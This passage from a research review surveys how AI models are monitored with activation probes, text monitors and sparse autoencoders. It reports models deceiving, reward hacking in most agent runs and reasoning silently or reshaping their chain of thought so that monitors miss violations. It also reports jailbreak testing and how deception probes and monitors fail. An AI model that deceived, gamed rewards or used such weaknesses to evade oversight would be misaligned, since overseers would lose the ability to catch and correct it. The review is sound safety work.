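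Adding a direction is called steering. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) is the most systematic test of whether a probe's direction can also steer a model. It uses Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and covers six model sizes (160 million to 12 billion parameters), eight checkpoints (step 1,000 to step 143,000) and four families of short-answer tasks. At every size, a logistic probe could read the target property with an AUROC of at least 0.990 by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The models' own answers took far longer to reflect the property. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the answer scores rose from 0.524, close to guessing, to 0.909 at the last checkpoint.

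Xun then added each probe's direction back into the layer it came from, measured the designated answer's lead over its nearest rival, and compared the result with adding random directions of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction did no better or worse than random ones. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the answer. It helped in only one, the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and the effect had gone by step 16,000. About two of the 48 should cross the significance threshold by chance, so the single success is probably noise.

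This is good evidence that a nearly perfect probe may not provide a direction that can steer the model, but weaker evidence that the models did not use the property. The tasks were narrow, each edit changed only one place, and for the three largest models the biggest effect on the grid was no larger than the method's noise. A replication on two OLMo-2 models supported the same conclusion, but more weakly. Xun also steered along directions from logistic regression, which contain corrections like the −2 for formality.

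In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared both kinds of direction in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For deception and for recognising high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected best on unfamiliar data, and the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), the pattern reversed, perhaps because the sycophantic and candid replies differed only in their final words. Steering mostly changed the model's verdict on whether somebody else's transcript was deceptive, and hardly changed what the model itself wrote. When another model rated the steered model's answers on the two unfamiliar deception tests, steering shifted the ratings by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale.

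### Deception probes

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if the direction it measures doesn't affect the model's behavior. If activation along some direction reliably rises when a model lies, a monitor can use it to detect lying. Much of the interest in safety probes rests on the hope of finding such directions.

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the best-known deception probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each training pair contained the same true fact twice, cut off five words before the end, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. Since the words of the fact were identical, any difference in the activations on those words had to come from the instructions. The probe was a logistic regression at layer 22 of 80, and a response's score was the average of its token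 scores.

They tested the probe on material very different from truncated facts: a model concealing insider trading, a model deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation, and characters with a motive to lie. On the last of these, it had an AUROC of 0.964, according to Bajwa and Poesio. Their headline result was that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. That is still impressive for a probe trained only on halves of encyclopedia facts.

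Later results are mostly worse, and several suggest that the probes detect the instruction to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained similar probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probes separated these answers from honest ones just as well as they separated real lies, with AUROCs of about 0.998 or higher for both. They may have detected an intention to deceive, as Kumar allows, or only the prompt. In the largest model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive.

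Kumar also had the models answer in styles such as a pirate's, a poet's or a robot's, and the largest model's probe then performed no better than chance. A new probe trained on four of the styles averaged 0.983 on four others. Much of the fragility therefore comes from narrow training data, and developers can fix it for the kinds of variation they think to include.

A lie-detection probe can respond to whether a model followed instructions, a problem most builders had not considered. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes they tried scored far below 0.5 because they classified obedient answers as truthful. The one earlier probe that did well had its direction reversed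 and failed elsewhere.

They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther. A probe trained on Apollo's instructed pairs scored 0.862 when the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true answers followed an ordinary one. It scored 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. They then trained another probe on simple facts plus questions the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that truth and obedience no longer coincided. This probe scored 0.976 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. I find this the most encouraging result for deception probes because it came from changing the training data while keeping the probe linear.

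Lies that a model is trained to tell may be different again. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and checked their written reasoning for the belief. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these, where guessing gives 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still carried some information, but a threshold set on ordinary chat was nearly useless. The probe also did badly when the researchers prompted a model to keep the user's gender secret rather than training it to do so, which suggests that the type of lie explains part of the drop.

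*Rift* (2026), however, reports that a detector built on Qwen models detected deception in two other model families it had not seen, and that detection carried over between languages even after the honest prompts were padded to match the length of the deceptive ones. These results are compatible with the failures if prompted lying has a shared signature that comes partly from being told to lie.

Neither specialised probes nor more powerful detectors have solved the problem so far. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes for single types of deception, and the probe meant for a given type ranked among the top three on that type in only 8 of 16 cases. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to judge whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only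 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Mixing more types into the training data didn't help.

One problem is that nobody is sure which examples are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a deceptive answer may be a trained reflex, like an opossum playing dead, or role-play, or a sincere statement if the prompt has changed what the model believes. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model recheck their labels, about a quarter changed. A probe trained on doubtful labels learns whatever the examples labelled as lies have in common, and its test score is equally doubtful.

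### What larger models and more labels buy

Probe performance is fairly predictable when the labels are sound. Wu and Wei used their minimal pairs to build six datasets, covering truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is random guessing and 0 is perfect.

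With a million labels, error falls as a power of model size. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, using a probe that reads every layer and token, the fit is

E(N) = 0.15 × N^−0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model cuts the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 at half a billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. With fewer labels, D, the error lies somewhere between guessing and that floor:

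E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the error floor is about 0.10. The formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000, so more than 100,000 labels are hardly worth the money. Larger models need fewer labels because of the √N in the formula.

Laws of the same form fitted the other model families and tasks, with different constants. Doubling the model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Laws fitted to a family's smaller models predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the errors of the two largest of those smaller models. The laws also helped to choose between probes. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, they predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake a simple last-token probe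 at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

A probe on a 72-billion-parameter model, trained with a million labels, still has an error of 0.056 on plain facts, so earlier reports of a 0.001 error from a few hundred or a few thousand examples probably mean that the task had a shortcut. The laws describe only test examples built the same way as the training examples, so they don't predict how a probe will do on a new kind of lie. A larger model may not help there. Kumar found that, under ordinary training, changes of style hurt probes more on larger models.

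### Properties nobody labelled

To build a probe, a researcher must specify the property she is looking for, the layer and the data, so probes are well suited to testing a stated hypothesis. Before collecting any data, Kumar wrote down that if deception were a single direction, a probe trained on one kind of deception should reach 0.90 on all the others. None of the four models came close to meeting this criterion.

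The same narrowness makes a probe nearly useless for finding something unexpected. Its score depends on one direction, and any change at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. In the three-number example, the third number could go from 1 to 1,000 without affecting the score. Lee and Kondor define the set of directions that no probe in a bank can detect. Fifty probes at one layer of Qwen3-8B leave at least 4,046 of the 4,096 dimensions unmeasured. Someone has to suspect a property and label examples of it before a probe can measure it.

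A probe's mistakes can show that an unidentified property is misleading it, but not which property. On Google's Gemma 4, von Klinski and colleagues tested a probe designed by Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's activations as the model answers the question "Did you lie?". The probe passed the obedience test almost perfectly, along with tests for two other confounders: how likely an answer is and what the character believes. But it scored 0.171 on true and false answers given under the same character's prompt. Another property was probably misleading it, and nobody has yet worked out which.

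## Monitoring every run: probes and text monitors

Researchers testing a deception probe choose the texts and know how many are deceptive, but a company monitoring its whole service has to take whatever users send, and almost all of it is harmless. Cost also matters more at this scale. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of the service. The monitor also has to be fast, because a chatbot shows its answer as it writes, and a warning that arrives after the answer is finished is too late. Some inputs are far longer than anything in the training data, and people keep finding new uses for the model. The biggest problem is that the content the monitor is meant to catch is so rare.

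### Ninety-five true flags and ten thousand false ones

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 95 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take about 840 hours.

Catching more of the harmful requests hardly helps, since a perfect catch rate would add only five true flags. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave 100 false flags, and about half of all flags would then be correct. AUROC can hide this problem because it summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that would produce too many false alarms to be usable.

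*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe trained to detect conversations in which a mistake by the model could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probe reads layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the training examples, and the researchers removed those that were too easy to classify from simple word counts. On six outside datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health, the mean AUROC was above 0.91. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best text monitor caught 55%.

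Neither could safely block users by itself. A probe can still be a useful first filter if a false alarm only leads to a closer look, and McKenzie and colleagues found that theirs caught far more at false alarm rates of 20% to 40%. It also improved significantly when they added as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it would be used, so updating it as that setting changes takes fairly little labelled data. Some of its mistakes were crude. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

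### A cheap stage before an expensive one

A company can check every request with a monitor that takes little compute, and use a more compute-intensive monitor only on the requests the first one flags. The first monitor can then have a low threshold. Suppose it flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and that the second monitor is the one from the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Requests the expensive monitor reads | Harmful requests caught | False flags |
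|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive monitor on everything | 1,000,000 | 95 | 9,999 |
| Cheap stage first, errors unrelated | 50,094 | 94 | 500 |
| Cheap stage first, same requests mislead both | 50,094 | 95 | 9,999 |

The first stage cuts the expensive monitor's work by 95% in either case, but it removes false flags only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If the cheap monitor also flags every harmless request that the expensive one would flag, staging saves money but leaves the reviewers with as much work as before.

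Some evidence suggests that probes and text monitors make different mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues sent the requests with middling probe scores to a text monitor and averaged the two scores. A fine-tuned monitor with a billion parameters did worse than the probe, but the two together did better than either alone. With the strongest text monitor, a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama, adding the probe reduced computation but did not improve on the monitor's best performance.

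### Finding a short request in a long input

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because people who defend computers ask about the same weaknesses as people who attack them. When Kramár and colleagues set the probes' thresholds, they gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attack requests and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions.

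Most of the probes were trained on short prompts and tested on both short and long ones, some with more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of the attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the average, missed 10% in short prompts and 88% in long ones.

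Averaging token scores can miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request takes up 20 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, and those tokens score 3 each while all the others score −1. The average is −0.9999, almost the same as for harmless code. Taking the highest token score instead gives 3, but a single stray token in 900,000 tokens of harmless code might score 8, which would rank the harmless prompt above the harmful one. A third method averages each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. The harmful prompt still scores 3, while the harmless prompt with the stray token scores −0.1.

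Kramár and colleagues tried more elaborate versions of both alternatives. Their MultiMax design takes the highest token score along each of several learned directions and adds them up. One version missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless prompts. The design they selected takes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but took 22 times as much compute. They also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced probes that resembled MultiMax.

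Across all the tests, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a text monitor, had 2.04%, and the smaller Flash Lite had 3.71%. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as these monitors. Using the probe and consulting Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide.

The probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, or about 7,000 false flags per million, so it needs a second stage. Google has used these findings to put probes into the public version of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

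### Stopping an answer partway

The Gemini study covers only what users send. Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also checks the model's answer and can cut it off. It is designed to stop jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first published version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

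The new version starts with a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and updates its score at each token. Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange rather than a single token. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues gave most weight to the tokens on which the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token would not stop an answer. In tests on a fixed set of attacks, the probe did worse when it read fewer layers.

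The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a text classifier, which the researchers built by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score for these exchanges weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The researchers ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it act. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it used about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier design, which ran one text classifier on everything. A two-stage system made of two text classifiers, with newer models and more efficient software, had already reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, and putting a probe in front reduced it by a further factor of about eight.

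A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. Nobody knows how many of them would have been mistakes, because the number of attacks in the traffic is unknown. If there were 100 attacks, at least 400 of the refusals would have been mistakes.

Testers invited by Anthropic spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The researchers' version of the previous system had 13 in 695,000. This is encouraging, but a single discovery is too few to show that the final system is more robust than the two intermediate ones, which had 2 in 226,000 and 5 in 569,000. There is stronger evidence that the new system needs less compute than that it protects better.

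Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different monitors ranked the same attempts. The probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other, even though all were trained on similar data. A company that uses two stages of monitoring therefore probably gains more from combining a probe with a text classifier than from using two text classifiers.

### A target that is not rare

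Reward hacking means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is scored, rather than by doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three downloadable models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Goodfire's examples include copying a remembered solution and reasoning about hidden tests, so a broad definition may explain part of this rate.

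At such rates, few flags are false alarms. If half of a million runs involve reward hacking, the monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises 475,000 true flags and 5,000 false ones, so 99% of its flags are correct. Flags can also help engineers find faulty training tasks. If most runs on a task set off the probe, the scoring is probably at fault, and an engineer can fix it without knowing whether each flag was right.

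Goodfire computed a direction in the models' activations by taking a difference of means between simple synthetic code examples, then searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One passage describes manufacturers designing computers to do well on a speed test rather than to be fast, and another describes an image model that hid information it would need later. These passages support Goodfire's reading of the direction as something like gaming a measure, but they don't show that every moderately high score has that meaning.

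According to Goodfire, its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that text monitors reading the models' written reasoning miss. This is a good reason to run both kinds of monitor, but a comparison of the two also has to count the false positives from each. Goodfire also favours probes because of the number of transcripts to be checked. A recent Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read, and Goodfire considers running a second language model over everything too slow and expensive.

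### What text monitors can and cannot see

Text monitors can read everything a model writes but none of its activations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical practice. An operator can tell a text monitor in plain language what to look for, without labelled examples, and can change the instructions the same day. The monitor can also compare an action with what the user allowed and explain why it flagged the action, though the explanation may be wrong. When a company replaces its model, it has to refit its probes to the new activations, but a text monitor can read the new model's output immediately.

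AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Written reasoning has been an important part of that evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

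Giving a text monitor more to read can make it worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulated security test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI did not explain the difference or say how many records the comparison included. The monitor may have accepted plausible justifications, or two models from the same family may tend to miss the same things. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on other research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

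Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, says that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps. Those problems are estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way. When a model can do more work without writing it down, a text monitor has less to read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

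OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and that some changes to a model's architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

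Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, as OpenAI says. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning in ordinary use. But OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent, and better prediction is a main goal for developers of new models. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests that faulty rewards could also make reasoning harder to monitor, as could training that penalises a model for what a monitor finds in its reasoning.

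Financial Express reports that OpenAI is looking into monitoring activations. Probes have the advantage of not needing the model to write anything. But researchers usually label a probe's training examples by what a model wrote or did, so a good score on those examples does not show that the probe will recognise the same property when it doesn't appear in the model's text.

### A thousand probes at once

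If each probe covers one property, a company might try running hundreds. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) tested how many could run together. Its probes use short logical rules over features from sparse autoencoders instead of weighted sums of raw activations. One probe, which sorts workplace support requests into IT and human resources, fires if either of two features is active. A person can read such a rule and may notice if it relies on a shortcut in the training data.

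On 24 text classification tasks with Google's Gemma 2 9B, these probes averaged 80.5% accuracy using fewer than four features each, compared with 83.8% for the best conventional activation probes. With 1,000 GateWatch probes running at once, the model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. Ordinary linear probes in the same software kept 95% to 96%, so the logical rules contribute little to the speed. The experiment doesn't show that such a large bank of probes would catch unsafe behaviour in live traffic, because some of the 1,000 probes were synthetic and the accuracy tests used fixed datasets.

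The accuracy results also suggest that such a bank would be bad at tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other. GateWatch did 5.6 points worse on these tasks than a probe with access to 16,000 features from one layer, though it did better than the probe on tasks such as spotting spam, where the presence of certain concepts decides the answer. Judging whether an agent has exceeded its instructions also depends on such a relationship, since it requires comparing the action with the instructions.

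False alarms add up when a company runs many probes at once. If 1,000 probes each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are unrelated, almost every harmless request sets off at least one. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each probe could flag only about one harmless request in 100,000. Real probes share some errors, which lowers the combined rate, but a company that adds probes still has to raise their thresholds to hold that rate, and each probe then misses more of what it is meant to detect.

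A large bank of probes can also miss faults that nobody anticipated. Suppose a company ran 4,096 probes with independent directions on one layer of Qwen3-8B. Anyone could calculate the layer's 4,096 activations from the probes' scores, so any change in the layer would change at least one score. But each alarm would still correspond to a property that somebody had thought of and labelled. An unexpected fault might shift hundreds of scores slightly without taking any of them over its threshold. An anomaly score for the whole pattern could use those small shifts, but it wouldn't identify the fault.

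McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe suggests a partial remedy because it detects a type of situation rather than a particular fault. It can pass risky conversations to a text monitor instructed to report anything wrong, including problems nobody listed. However, the text monitor checks only the conversations the probe passes on.

A company can cover some of the rest by also sending the text monitor a random sample. Sampling one request in a thousand yields 1,000 out of a million. A fault that affects 1% of requests should appear in that sample about ten times. But if only 100 requests in the million are harmful, there is about a 90% chance that the sample contains none of them.

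## Sparse autoencoders: listing what a layer represents

Before each probe in a bank can be trained, someone has to name a property and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a long list of features from unlabelled text, and people or language models then work out what each feature means. If the list were complete and the interpretations were correct, anyone could use it to see what a layer represents on any input. SAEs fall well short of that, but they can still reveal things that nobody thought to look for.

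### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

An SAE is a small network that takes the activation vector h from one layer, usually one token at a time, and tries to reproduce it. The encoder turns h into a code z, which has one number for every feature on the list. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching number in z determines how much of that direction to add. Training adjusts the weights over a large amount of text to reduce

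loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared reconstruction error, and the rest is a penalty that grows with the numbers in the code. The code is usually many times longer than h, so without the penalty an SAE could reproduce h perfectly using features that mean nothing. The penalty pushes most of those numbers to zero. Like superposition, it relies on few concepts being active at once.

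Suppose h is (3, 1, 2) and the list has four features. The encoder reads h along each feature's direction, with no offsets.

| Feature | Direction | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0) | 3.0 |
| Capital city | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 |
| Poetry | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Code | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.2 |

Keeping only France and capital city gives 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.32, 1.76). The squared error is 0.16, or about 1% of the squared length of h. Keeping all four features gives (3.12, 2.32, 1.60) and a larger squared error of 1.92, because poetry overlaps with capital city, so the decoder adds their shared content twice.

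In the top-k variant, the software keeps the k largest numbers in the code and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty. With k = 2, it would keep France and capital city. An SAE with the penalty has to learn offsets that set poetry and code to zero, and it tends to understate the features it keeps. For example, if λ is 0.1, lowering France from 3 to 2.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

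SAEs are large. One with 65,536 features for one layer of Qwen3-8B would have about 537 million weights. A set covering all 36 layers would have 19 billion, more than twice as many as the model itself, so researchers often study only one or a few layers.

### Names for features

Tens of thousands of features are too many to name by hand, so language models usually name them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. The researchers show a language model ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask for a label that fits the activating phrases, such as "mentions of dogs".

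Researchers score a name by testing how well it predicts when the feature will be active on other texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested each name on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. For SAEs with about 32,000 features, the names averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter scored below 0.62. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a model predict how strongly each passage would activate the feature, and scored the name by the rank correlation between the predicted and true values.

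The names given to an SAE's features can score well on average even when the features are a poor list of what the layer represents. The DeepMind team imagines an SAE in which most features each respond to one pair of words, while a few unintelligible features that are always active account for most of the reconstruction. The names would still score very well on average. The team therefore recommends giving more weight to features that are active more often.

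Names can also be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic name was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent tries to fix such errors by writing new test prompts and revising the name when it fails them. The agent found that a feature with a name about understanding technology responded to informal French. A revised name ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the names. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because up to four revised names competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised name would rank first 80% of the time.

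### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have produced some memorable demonstrations, such as a version of Anthropic's Claude that brought the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers, but they have also lost to simple methods in large comparisons. Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile these results in *Position* (ICML 2026, first circulated in 2025), arguing that SAEs are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones.

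In a known-concept task, the researcher starts with a concept, for example to detect texts about dogs or make a model less sycophantic. In an unknown-concept task, she has to find the concept, for example to learn what makes people click on a headline. The concept she finds may be familiar, since she can understand surprise without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Peng and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. The code contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier that reads only the code starts at a disadvantage. For steering, prompting is hard to beat because developers have already trained chat models to follow instructions. An unreliable feature directly harms a detector but does less damage in a search for hypotheses, because the researcher can check each candidate before believing it.

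### Detection and steering

Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, plus SAE probes that read only the features differing most between the two classes. They then used validation data to pick the best method for each task, with and without SAE probes among the options. Adding SAE probes changed the choice for 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance.

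The researchers had expected SAEs to help when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, but found no average gain in any of these conditions. SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar data. In one case, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 after translation into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all, so anyone who relied on its name when using it as a detector would miss the phrase in French.

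Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak comparison can easily make SAEs look good. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. Taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text raised the figure to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines also combined tokens, using attention probes.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts taken from the published names of SAE features. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, based on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

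| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature, chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Using labelled examples to choose the feature closed about 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and linear probes. Most of the gap therefore came from the features' automatic names rather than the features themselves. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these names often describe particular words and miss more abstract meanings. The detection test was also fairly easy, since a word-counting method scored 0.914. Choosing features with labelled examples did not improve steering, but linear probes steered even worse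 than SAEs, so poor steering is not unique to SAEs.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues had also found, in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), that prompting was better than SAEs at steering, and they too attributed part of the SAEs' poor performance to wrongly named features. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tried to name features correctly by matching them to the tags that users put on posts in Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with the best-matched features scored close to what Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but below prompting.

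This result shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that a given concept is likely to have such a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts that matched an SAE feature well, and tuned the steering strength for each. The LoRA score came from an earlier set of concepts. Prompting also did better on the new set, so the new concepts may have been easier.

### A negative result and an objection

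Google DeepMind's team compared an ordinary linear probe with probes that read a few SAE features. The task was detecting harmful requests, which matters for monitoring, and the test set included jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. SAE probes with five or more features were almost perfect on familiar requests but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAEs on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team had expected the SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because a probe that reads only a few features would have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

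After this result and similar ones elsewhere, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed a layer into understandable features might not yield probes that generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still looked bad for SAEs, because it implied that they had failed to find the right concepts.

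A commenter on the team's post also objected that the researchers had defined harmful intent themselves, while the model might use a slightly different concept. An SAE could have found the model's concept correctly and still performed worse on the researchers' labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still looked bad for SAEs, because it implied that they had failed to find the right concepts.

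The experiment is good evidence that a company should not build its monitor for harmful requests from SAE features. It is much weaker evidence about how completely SAEs list a model's concepts, and Marks seems right on that narrower point.

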